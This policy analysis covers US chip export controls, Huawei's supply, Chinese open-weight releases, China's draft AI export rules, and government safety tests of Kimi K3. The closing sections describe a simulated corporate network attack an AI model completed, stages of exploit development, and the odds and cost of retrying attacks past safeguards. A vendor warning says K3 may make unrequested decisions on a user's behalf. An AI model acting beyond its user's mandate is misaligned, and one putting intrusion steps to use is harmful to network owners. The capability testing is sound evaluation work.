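A Chinese lab might rent chips through intermediaries to conceal its involvement. BIS anticipated this and extended the rule to data centres whose non-Chinese customers train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. But a data centre may know little about its customers' customers, and each extra intermediary makes it harder for BIS to prove what the chip seller knew.

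A lab could also split its orders among operators. BIS adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, which share resources through physical or digital connections, so ten unconnected operators could perhaps each rent 700 H100s to the same lab. The lab couldn't combine them for one big training run, but it could use them to answer users, run experiments or generate attempts for reinforcement learning. The rule therefore restricts the main training run more than a lab's other work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule is also unclear on whether an operator must add up the computing power it provides to separate Chinese customers.

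Stockpiles will delay the rule's effect. DeepSeek reportedly has the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. These total 317 million TPP, about 26 times the limit, and if they are in China the rule doesn't affect DeepSeek's use of them. Operators abroad also keep the chips they have. Those that serve Chinese customers without a licence after February face "future export restrictions", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That threat is serious for a growing cloud company but much weaker for an operator that needs no more American chips.

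The rule depends heavily on sellers checking their customers, and Nvidia's record is poor. Only about three dozen of its 42,000 employees work on trade compliance, according to a New York Times investigation published in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Shipping records show that more than $800 million of equipment with Nvidia chips reached Megaspeed after Nvidia says it blocked sales to it. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional committee that he didn't deny reports of smuggling, according to The Business Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia chips were diverted to China, reversing denials*. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. The new presumption of knowledge should make sellers more careful, since they gain nothing by not checking their customers.

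The US government may not enforce the rule strictly. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, but BIS has to apply it, which WilmerHale sees as a sign of disagreement within the government. Republican leaders in Congress now support tighter controls, and The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes bills that would require location tracking in advanced chips and let Congress block licences for China. Location tracking would help most against smuggling, but it wouldn't reveal who was renting a chip that stayed in Malaysia.

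### What Huawei can supply

Huawei's Ascend 910C was the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips in 2025. It performs roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 12,800. That is 80% of an H200's and a little over a third of a B200's. Huawei's September 2025 road map would not close the gap soon. The Ascend 950, planned for 2026, would have a TPP of about 8,000, less than the 910C. The 960, planned for late 2027, would reach 16,000, about the level of the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022.

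Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of its 910C chips and does about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 180 quadrillion for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s. SemiAnalysis estimated that the Huawei system draws almost four times as much power, so each operation takes more than twice the electricity. Chinese companies can probably tolerate that, since China has been adding generating capacity quickly.

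Huawei's output is harder to establish. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The Financial Times had reported that Huawei planned to make 400,000, most of them the older 910B. If Huawei made 200,000 910Cs, they would have the total computing power of about 71,000 B200s, twice what ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia. K3's training run would need the computing power of roughly 5,600 to 8,400 910Cs, at most about 4% of the year's output.

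Huawei can therefore make enough chips for one lab's flagship model, but replacing all the chips that Chinese companies rent would take many more. Epoch AI estimates that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. If half of them served Chinese customers and each was as powerful as an H100, replacing that half would take 170,000 910Cs. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and they were planning to rent many more.

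Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, has to print its most advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet machines. It exposes each layer of the chip several times with older tools, and every extra step adds cost and the chance of a defect. The yield is the share of chips that work, so

cost per working chip = price of a wafer ÷ (chips per wafer × yield).

In early 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40 to 50% more than TSMC for comparable processes. A year later the paper reported that the yield for Huawei's AI chips was close to 40%, twice the previous year's. If TSMC's yield on a similar chip is 60%, a working Chinese chip costs about 1.45 × 60 ÷ 40 ≈ 2.2 times as much. A company cut off from Nvidia may be willing to pay that. The lost output is a bigger problem, because SMIC has a limited number of the machines it needs. At a 60% yield, it would get 50% more working chips from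 the same wafers.

Many of Huawei's processors came from TSMC rather than SMIC. CSIS reported in 2025 that buyers who hid their connection to Huawei had TSMC make more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, for Huawei's Ascend line. Each 910C chip uses two dies. The November rule also makes this harder, by leaving foreign factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip designed by a Chinese company isn't meant for a data centre.

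With that many processors in stock, Huawei may run out of memory first. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and in December 2024 the United States restricted its export to China. Huawei had stockpiled foreign memory before then. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, could produce about two million stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per 910C, that would be enough for 250,000 chips. Huawei has also developed its own memory, but the version announced for the first Ascend 950 reads data half as fast as the 910C's memory.

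### Serving users and training models

Chinese chips suit inference better than training. Inference depends mostly on memory speed, and the 910C reaches about two-thirds of the H200's 4.8 terabytes per second. And if one small group of inference chips fails, others can take over its work.

A lab can replace rented Nvidia chips indirectly by serving its users on Huawei chips and training on the Nvidia chips it already has in China. Moonshot may well need more chips to serve K3 to users than to train it, so the switch could free a large number. The remaining problem would be the chips' age, since those Moonshot bought legally are mostly Hoppers or older.

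Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work in step, and one failure can send the whole run back to the last saved copy. With N chips that each fail once every m hours on average,

average time between failures = m ÷ N.

If every chip fails once in five years, a cluster of 3,000 GB200s has a failure every 15 hours, while the 8,400 910Cs needed to replace it have one every 5 hours. Huawei doesn't publish its chips' failure rates, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.

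Software also makes switching difficult, because most labs wrote their training programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for controlling its chips. To use Huawei's Ascend chips, engineers have to rewrite or retune the routines that do the heaviest calculations, then find errors that may appear only at full scale. For example, DeepSeek tried to train on Huawei chips in 2025 and failed.

Some companies say they have managed it, or soon will:

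| Model | What the company or press says | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei, May 2025) | Trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips | Fair: a detailed technical report, but from the company that sells the chips |
| GLM-Image (Z.ai, January 2026) | Trained entirely on Huawei chips | Weak for large language models: the company's word, about a small image model |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan, 2026) | Trained entirely on specialised chips other than Nvidia's | Fairly good: DePue's analysis of the weights found no Nvidia pattern |
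| DeepSeek's next flagship | In training on Huawei chips | Weak: press reports about an unfinished model |
| Alibaba's next Qwen | In training on Alibaba's own chips | Moderate: the chief executive's statement about an unfinished model |

Huawei reported that it trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, at 30% of its Ascend chips' peak speed. That is within the range Denain and Wu assume for H800s, so Ascend chips can evidently train a large model when Huawei's own engineers run them. It is less clear whether an outside lab can do the same. Z.ai's GLM-Image has only about 16 billion parameters, and Z.ai started one of its two parts from an older language model, which may have been trained on other hardware.

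Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is the best evidence from outside Huawei that Chinese chips can replace rented ones. DePue found no usable pattern in the model, but also found none in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the lack of a pattern doesn't prove that Meituan avoided Nvidia chips.

The two unfinished models matter most, because DeepSeek and Alibaba are among China's strongest developers. AFP says only that DeepSeek is "reportedly" training on Huawei chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has spoken publicly about the next Qwen. AFP's wording is that Alibaba is training it "using in-house chips", which doesn't rule out Nvidia chips for part of the work. Executives also have reason to sound confident about domestic chips, because Beijing wants companies to use them. If both labs publish the weights, the models perform well, and there is no sign that Nvidia chips were used, the case that China still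 needs Nvidia for training will be much weaker.

### Do the controls backfire?

Huang and other critics say the controls help Huawei. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which can spend the income on developing better chips. Its customers also find and fix faults in its software. The critics argue that China will eventually stop needing American chips, and the US will lose both the sales and the power to withhold them. The Business Times' opinion article on Congress calls this the strongest argument against the controls, and Huang repeated it to lawmakers on 1 December.

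Reactions to the November rule partly support the argument. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors that Chinese labs would increasingly have to rely on domestic chips. Chen said the restrictions had made everyone more determined to switch, and Zhang Yi predicted that the change would become irreversible once Chinese hardware and software worked well together.

But Beijing wanted self-reliance long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014. In 2015 its industrial plan, *Made in China 2025*, set a target of 70% domestic content in core components and materials by 2025. Huawei announced the first Ascend 910 in October 2018, four years before the broad chip controls and several months before the United States put it on the Entity List.

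The controls changed Chinese companies' behaviour more than they changed the government's aims. Nvidia's large sales in China before the controls suggest that Chinese companies preferred its chips, whatever Beijing wanted. Those companies now have a commercial reason to buy Chinese chips, as the government had long wanted them to. This is the most convincing version of the argument that the controls backfired, because Huawei needed large customers willing to put up with its software.

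Washington allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to Chinese companies, but Nvidia hadn't sold any by late April 2026 because Beijing was holding up the purchases. This complicates the argument that US restrictions are the main thing protecting Huawei's home market, since lifting them doesn't end that protection if Beijing keeps Nvidia out.

Chinese companies seem to want the chips. A congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer says that Alibaba and ByteDance gave Nvidia edits to Washington's proposed sales conditions, and that Nvidia passed their views on to the US government (The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026)). The US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but some may not have been delivered, and the total may include weaker chips. Some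 H200s have since reached China, according to Reuters, which reported that a Chinese university with military ties bought them in October.

The controls may also explain part of Beijing's reluctance. After Washington banned one Nvidia chip after another, Chinese officials had good reason to doubt that H200 sales would last. Without the controls, China might have welcomed the chip, though its earlier industrial plans suggest it would still have limited its dependence on foreign chips.

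Even if the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, the gain has to make up for the chips China didn't get. McGuire's estimate for CFR gives a sense of scale: three million H200s would exceed China's annual production until at least 2028 or 2029. That many H200s would equal about 3.7 million 910Cs, or more than 18 years of output at 200,000 a year.

A simple calculation shows how long a backfire might take. Assume that China produced computing power equal to 162,000 H200s in 2025 (200,000 910Cs), that its output doubles every year if Nvidia can sell freely, and that the controls raise the growth to 2.5 times a year:

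| Year | Output with sales | Output with controls | Total extra output since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 million | 0.4 million | 0.1 million |
| 2027 | 0.6 million | 1.0 million | 0.4 million |
| 2028 | 1.3 million | 2.5 million | 1.7 million |
| 2029 | 2.6 million | 6.3 million | 5.4 million |

All figures are in H200 equivalents. On these assumptions, the extra Chinese chips don't make up for three million missing H200s until 2029, and Chinese labs could have used the H200s three years earlier. The assumed boost is also generous, because more orders don't give SMIC better machines or CXMT more memory. If the boost is smaller, or Nvidia would have sold China more than three million chips, break-even comes later. A backfire is therefore less of a concern for someone who cares mainly about AI models in the next two or three years than for someone who cares about the chip industry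 in the 2030s.

A Chinese lab needs a US licence to use 758 H100s in Malaysia, yet Washington has approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese companies. If both policies last, labs that used to rent Blackwells abroad will have a strong incentive to buy H200s for use in China. An H200 has less than half the TPP of a B200, but it runs the software they already use. Beijing would then have to choose between letting its labs buy H200s as a quick replacement and reserving their orders for Huawei.

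## Do the controls explain why Chinese labs publish their weights?

The US controls are one reason among several. A lab without enough chips to serve all its customers gains more from publishing its weights than a lab with enough. But Chinese labs also publish to win trust abroad, attract engineers and keep up with each other, and they began before the shortage. Zhipu, now Z.ai, released the weights of GLM-130B with Tsinghua University in August 2022, two months before the first broad US controls. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed its own export rules for the largest models. These could eventually block some releases, whereas a chip shortage would only delay them.

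### Reaching users on other companies' chips

By publishing its weights, a lab that is short of chips can let other companies serve its model, some of them on Nvidia hardware that the lab could not legally buy. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of Brookings says that publishing lets a lab "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have invested in. He thinks limited compute makes publishing more attractive to Chinese labs but doesn't fully explain why they do it.

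Moonshot promised Kimi K3's weights when it launched the model, so the rush of customers that followed can't have prompted the decision to publish them, though the timing seems to fit the argument well. The company closed sign-ups three days after the launch and published the weights eight days later. At most, Moonshot could have made the promise because it expected to run short of computing power, as it had after K2 and K2.5.

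A simple model shows when publishing pays. Suppose a lab has enough chips to sell C tokens a day. If it keeps the model closed, it can charge a price p. If it publishes the weights, other companies sell H tokens a day of the same model, competition lowers the price to q, and the lab receives a share r of the other companies' revenue. Its income is

closed: p × C

open: q × (C + r × H)

so publishing brings in more when

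H / C > (p / q − 1) / r.

If competition lowers the price by 20% and the lab gets 20% of the other hosts' revenue, those hosts have to sell at least 1.25 times as many tokens as the lab does for the lab to lose no revenue. If they serve only customers for whom the lab has no room, total demand must be at least 2.25 times the lab's capacity. A lab badly short of chips may well meet that condition, but a lab that can serve everyone can't, because it could have sold every token the others sell.

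When r is zero, the lab loses direct income if publishing lowers the price by any amount. Moonshot published with r at zero until July 2026, so it must have expected other benefits.

### What the K3 licence changed

Willison (2026) compared the licences of K2 and K3. K2 used the permissive MIT licence with one added condition. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2". K3's licence keeps a similar rule and adds one for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million in revenue in any twelve months, the company "must enter into a separate agreement" with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially.

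The limit applies to the whole group's revenue, so almost every sizeable cloud company exceeds it. The condition also covers more than hosting. Read literally, it would require Amazon, which sells access to models through its cloud business, to have an agreement even to use K3 in its online shop. A manufacturer that doesn't sell access to models can run K3 internally without paying.

In the model above, the licence raises r from zero to whatever Moonshot can negotiate. Interconnected, a blog on technology policy, predicts that most of these agreements will give Moonshot a share of the revenue. Moonshot would then lose less revenue to its chip shortage than it would with a closed model, because it would earn something from customers it lacks the chips to serve.

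Moonshot later priced K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. If competition from other hosts caused the whole cut, p / q is 1.5, and at a 20% share those hosts would have to sell 2.5 times as much as Moonshot for publishing to pay. But the cut may have had other causes. K3.1 Pro uses a form of attention in some layers that makes long texts cheaper to process.

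K3's licence doesn't meet the usual standard for open source software, which is that anyone may use it for any purpose, including to compete with its author. K3 is still open-weight, and little has changed for universities since K2. For cloud companies, K3 is now a commercial product, although the weights are free to download. The restriction is purely legal, so an unlicensed host could ignore it in a country where Moonshot can't easily sue.

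The agreements also give governments something to regulate. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that American courts would let the government ban the mere use of downloaded weights, since a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. The US government has clearer powers to block a contract with Moonshot, which is plainly a business transaction. If it used those powers, Moonshot could lose its American hosting revenue while the weights remained available.

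### Motives that have little to do with chips

Moonshot's history is the best evidence that a chip shortage isn't enough to make a lab publish its weights. The company was founded in 2023, after the controls began, yet its first Kimi model was closed. According to Interconnected, the model was so poorly received that Moonshot decided to open the next ones. It seems to have done so mainly to get attention, and it succeeded. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that its open models were good and cheap.

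Some labs that face no chip shortage also publish their weights. Meta could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford when it released Llama in 2023. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models too, though not their best.

Trust gives Chinese labs a stronger motive to publish their weights than it gives American ones. Many foreign companies won't send confidential data to a Chinese company's servers, but they may run a Chinese model on their own servers. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten AI 3.0, which was Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026 and received some government funding, is based on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is based on Alibaba's Qwen. More chips for DeepSeek or Alibaba would not have made a closed model suitable for these projects. But James Landay, a computer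 scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that even with published weights, users can't tell what went into a model whose training data is secret.

There is less evidence about recruitment. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that open release was more a cultural choice than a commercial one, and that it made a company attractive to engineers. The appeal to engineers is plausible, because researchers get public credit for work that a closed lab would keep secret. But competitors can also use that credit to decide whom to hire, and DeepSeek has since lost core researchers to other companies.

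Competition at home makes it hard for a single lab to stop publishing its weights. A startup that charges for a closed model has to persuade customers that the model is clearly better than several free ones. This pressure would remain even if every Chinese lab had twice as many chips, although the labs might then compete by offering better service instead.

The government has encouraged openness, but mostly after labs had already started publishing their weights. On 17 July 2026, the day after K3's launch, Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, 2026). DeepSeek had released R1 18 months earlier. Official support may make labs more confident that they can keep publishing, but it can't explain why they started. Other parts of the government were already more cautious than Xi's remark suggests. Homeland Security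 Newswire notes that the planning ministry tied open-source sharing to systems for checking compliance.

### Labs that keep their best models closed

Alibaba publishes the weights of many models but has offered the most advanced version of Qwen only through its own cloud. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by mid-November 2026 Alibaba had also released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without weights.

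The difference in policy between Alibaba and Moonshot fits the model of hosting income. Alibaba owns data centres and can serve far more users than Moonshot can, so it loses more hosting income when other companies host its best model. But a cloud company has a reason to keep customers on its own platform even when chips are short. Alibaba raised its prices for AI computing in 2026, so it probably didn't have much capacity to spare. The two companies differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the difference in policy comes from chips.

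### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48. It proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It also introduced a registration system that took effect the same day.

| | Registration | Licensing |
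|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 16 October | Proposed |
| Duration | Until the revised list takes effect | Permanent, once adopted |
| Technologies | All 40 | 26, with a ban on the other 14 |
| What the exporter does | Reports the export to the commerce ministry in advance | Obtains the ministry's permission |

Exporters must register when they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign control. The ministry can add further cases. According to ChinaTalk (2026), the rule on foreign control would cover deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore; the Chinese authorities had to undo that purchase through an investment review. Exporters must also register exports that were under way but not finished on 16 October.

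It is less clear whether a lab must register before it posts weights for anyone to download. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives licensing model weights to foreigners as an example of an export that needs registration, and releasing weights under a public licence arguably counts as this too. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. Companies must decide for themselves whether the requirement applies.

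The proposed licence requirement for large models covers their weights, source code and architecture, along with methods for training and running them efficiently. It would apply to a model that

- took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train,
- has at least two trillion parameters, or
- ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export.

Any one of these is enough to require a licence. ChinaTalk, Jincheng Tongda & Neal, and Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), all read the draft this way. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, suggests that the size threshold applies only to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could harm national security or public safety if leaked. Bloomberg probably merged two conditions, since Akin lists such data as a separate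 reason to require a licence.

The draft treats open releases generously. In a statement reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry promised automatic licences for open-sourcing AI, so that companies could in effect export as soon as they filed. Technology that is already public would need no licence at all. For a model above one of the thresholds, the rules would work roughly as follows:

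| How foreign users get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | No licence |
| As a lightweight version on their own devices | No licence |
| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| From the lab's own data centre abroad | Automatic licence available |
| From another company's data centre abroad, before the weights are public | Apparently an ordinary licence |
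| By using weights that are already public | No licence |

If a company with Moonshot's business model publishes its weights before making agreements with foreign hosts, the exemption should apply because the weights are already public. If it gives the weights to cloud partners early so that they can offer the model on launch day, it may need an ordinary licence. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute warned that the new requirements could delay or prevent such partnerships, and thought it unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

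### Which Kimi models would need a licence?

The draft doesn't apply to K2.5 or K3 now, because their weights are already public. If Moonshot were exporting them for the first time, the thresholds would apply as follows:

| Threshold | K2.5 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | No: about 6 × 10²⁴ | No: about 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Two trillion parameters | No: 1 trillion | Yes: 2.8 trillion |
| Top ten at the time of export | Probably in January 2026, probably not by October | Yes in July 2026: third on Artificial Analysis' index |
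| Licence needed in October 2026 | Probably not | Yes |

If a model had to meet all three conditions, the rule would cover neither K2.5 nor K3. ChinaTalk found that no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 was estimated to have reached 10²⁶ FLOP.

The size threshold catches Chinese models much earlier than the compute threshold because they are so sparse. K3 uses 3.7% of its parameters for each token. A model with exactly two trillion parameters and the same proportion would have about 74 billion active parameters. Training it on 31 trillion tokens, as many as K2.5 saw, would take

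6 × 74 billion × 31 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or a seventh of the compute threshold. Chinese labs can therefore need a licence long before they train on an American scale. A lab could avoid the size threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, but that would conflict with the industry's plans. Alibaba announced in September that it intended to build models with 5 to 10 trillion.

A lab that stayed small might still meet the top-ten condition, which is broad. It covers rankings of overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other measures, published by established Chinese or foreign testers and large platforms. K2.5, for example, beat Gemini 3 Pro on one mathematics contest, so a ranking for mathematics alone might have put it in the top ten.

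### After the consultation

The consultation closed on 15 November without an immediate decision. Five days later, Akin said the scope of both the licensing and registration requirements was unsettled. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the changes a proposal. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, writing in the state-run newspaper Global Times (*The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, 2026), repeated the promise of immediate approval for open releases.

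Moonshot kept publishing in the meantime. It announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October, a week after registration began, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. It released them that day, before the consultation closed. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so size alone would bring it under the draft rules. It came only thirteenth on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they handle real users' tasks, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. ChinaTalk pointed out that labs have a reason to hurry, because weights published before the rules become final should be exempt.

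Some labs have changed what they publish. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training. According to Metro Libre, the published version solved 81% of the problems on Moonshot's internal hacking test, while an unrestricted version solved 90.5%.

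Moonshot is unlikely to have made that change in the week between the draft and the announcement of K3.1 Pro. It may have known about the draft in advance, since the commerce ministry says it consulted the main companies beforehand, or it may have had its own worries about misuse. Alibaba's decision to withhold its flagship's weights is also hard to attribute to the draft, because the company had kept its best models on its own cloud before.

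### Would tighter US controls mean more open models?

Tighter US controls would probably lead Chinese labs to publish a larger share of their models, but the labs would have fewer strong models to publish. A lab with fewer chips has to turn away more customers, so it loses less by letting others host its model. The November 2026 rule on remote access adds to this incentive. It limits how much computing power a Malaysian data centre may rent to Moonshot, but a Malaysian company that downloads Moonshot's K3 and sells it to its own non-Chinese customers apparently isn't renting anything to Moonshot, so the limit wouldn't apply.

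The same rule makes the next model harder to train. Reuters' source thought that losing overseas computing could double the time between Moonshot's major releases. If it did, the public would get half as many of these models, even if Moonshot published the weights of every one. Moonshot would also need more income from each model, which probably means stricter licences for the companies that host it. If the US instead let Chinese labs buy more chips, some labs might follow Alibaba and keep their best models for their own customers.

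China's own rules should delay most open releases less than a lack of chips does, if automatic licensing works as the ministry promises. Even ordinary licensing would take less than six months if officials met their deadlines. China's existing technology export regulations give them 30 working days to review an application and another 15 to check the contract, about nine weeks in total. A nine-week wait would still be a big change for Moonshot, which published K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after opening the model to users.

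But unlike a chip shortage, a refused licence can stop a lab from posting a finished model. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't stopping the release of open models but is making clear that it can. It has the most reason to block the strongest models, especially those that are good at hacking.

A lab without enough chips finishes its model late, which delays both the API and the weights. A lab waiting for a Chinese export licence can still open its API on schedule, because the draft doesn't restrict API access. If K4 goes on sale and its weights don't follow for months, the chip controls are unlikely to be the cause of the delay.

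## What have safety tests of these models found?

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 could complete a simulated attack on a company network, though much less reliably than the best US models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Ten months earlier, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models far easier to misuse than American ones. The developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, have published little about safety. Dangerous capability, weak refusals and missing documentation are separate problems, though they are often merged into the claim that Chinese open-weight models are unsafe. A model that can break into a network may refuse to do so, a model that obeys every harmful request may be too weak to do much damage, and a developer that publishes no safety tests may still have run some.

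### What the developers published

The main text of Moonshot's paper *Kimi K2.5* contains no safety evaluation. American labs usually report a new model's risks in a document called a system card. The paper cites the one Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 two months before K2.5 came out. Besides benchmark scores, that card covers refusals of harmful requests, resistance to hijacking, signs of deceptive behaviour and help with biological weapons.

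The closest thing to a safety test in Moonshot's published results for K2.5 is CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities in real open-source software from a general description of the weakness. K2.5 scored 41.3, compared with 50.6 for Opus 4.5 and 17.3 for DeepSeek V3.2. Moonshot presents the result as a strength, which is reasonable because defenders need this skill as much as attackers do. But the score doesn't show which requests K2.5 would refuse.

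Moonshot says that during K2.5's reinforcement learning, other models graded its open-ended answers for qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, the right amount of detail and strict obedience to instructions. Moonshot's examples don't include refusing harmful requests, although the list may be incomplete.

Moonshot AI published a launch post and a model card for K3. The model card is a shorter document that accompanies the weights. Neither contains safety test results, but the launch post warns of "excessive proactiveness". It says that because K3's training emphasised long and difficult tasks, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it runs into a small problem or an unclear request. Moonshot advises developers who need firm limits to write them into K3's instructions. The warning is useful to anyone who gives K3 access to files or a payment system, but Moonshot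 doesn't report how often the problem occurs or how well such instructions prevent it.

The model card gives refusal figures for American models but not for K3. On Moonshot AI's in-house coding benchmark, which has 80 tasks, some of them on security, Claude Fable 5 refused one task and passed 13 to a weaker model. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards intervened on 10, and GPT-5.5 refused 3. Moonshot disclosed these figures because refusals can lower a model's score. Strict safeguards can hinder programming work, since Fable 5's interfered with more than one task in six.

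DeepSeek's V4 paper has no section devoted to safety either. Its evaluation sections cover standard benchmarks, Chinese writing, search, office work and coding.

Outsiders also know little about the training data. NVIDIA, which hosts K3 for developers, notes in its own model card that Moonshot did not disclose which datasets it used in early training or how it collected and labelled them. American labs rarely describe their data in more than broad terms, so the two countries differ less on this than on safety tests.

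### The joint test of Kimi K3

The two institutes published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after K3 opened to users and four days before Moonshot released the weights. They tested only hacking ability, using two tests.

The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It consists of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack. It earns partial credit for each stage: triggering the flaw, crashing the program, reading and writing memory at will, taking control of which instructions the program runs next, and running any code the attacker chooses. The last stage, called arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker take control of the target.

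K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June. K3 never reached the last stage, which the strongest models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

Zero successes in 41 tasks doesn't mean that K3 can't do it. If K3 succeeded on a share *p* of such tasks, and the tasks were independent, the chance of seeing no success at all would be

(1 − p)⁴¹,

which falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 7%. K3's true rate could therefore be a few per cent. It is very unlikely to be anywhere near the strongest models' 49%. The test also covers a single, heavily defended piece of software, and K3 might do better against software that fewer experts have examined.

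The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines that AISI had also used for GLM-5.2. According to TechInformed, the attacker has to scout the network, break in through a website, steal passwords, move from machine to machine, and finally compromise the company's software supply chain and copy out its data. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. The later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so by step 17 K3 had probably done less than half of the work.

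K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while two American models had done so in six and seven of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network.

One success in ten is a very rough estimate. The usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. But even a 10% rate would be useful to an attacker who can try again, because the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

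1 − 0.9ⁿ,

or about 90% after 22 attempts. The testers allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. If nearly all of those are input, and 90% of the input is already in the cache, an attempt costs about $57 at Moonshot's launch prices, and 22 attempts cost about $1,250.

Real networks make repeated attempts harder. The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and K3 faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. On a monitored network, the first failed attempt that set off an alarm could alert the staff and end the attack. The designers also made sure that the attack could be completed, which a real attacker can't count on. Both simplifications make K3 look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company. They also help the American models, so they matter less when comparing the models.

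Another limitation is that the institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of the way K3 was hosted. K3's overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores are based on more tasks from more areas of hacking. K3's score is therefore less certain, and the institutes call the whole assessment preliminary.

### Why the US models had their safeguards off

The institutes tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. These filters and monitors work alongside the model and block some requests. Switching them off shows the most a model can do, so it is the right way to measure how far ahead American labs are. But the results overstate how much those models would help an attacker, because ordinary users get them with the safeguards on.

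A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the best American model completes the network attack 70% of the time without safeguards, and that safeguards block a share *s* of attempts. An ordinary user would then succeed at a rate of

0.7 × (1 − s).

K3 completed the attack 10% of the time with its safeguards in place. If American safeguards stop more than about 86% of attempts, K3 is more useful to an attacker who can't get around them, even though it is the weaker model. Whether the American safeguards stop that many is unknown because the institutes didn't publish results with them on.

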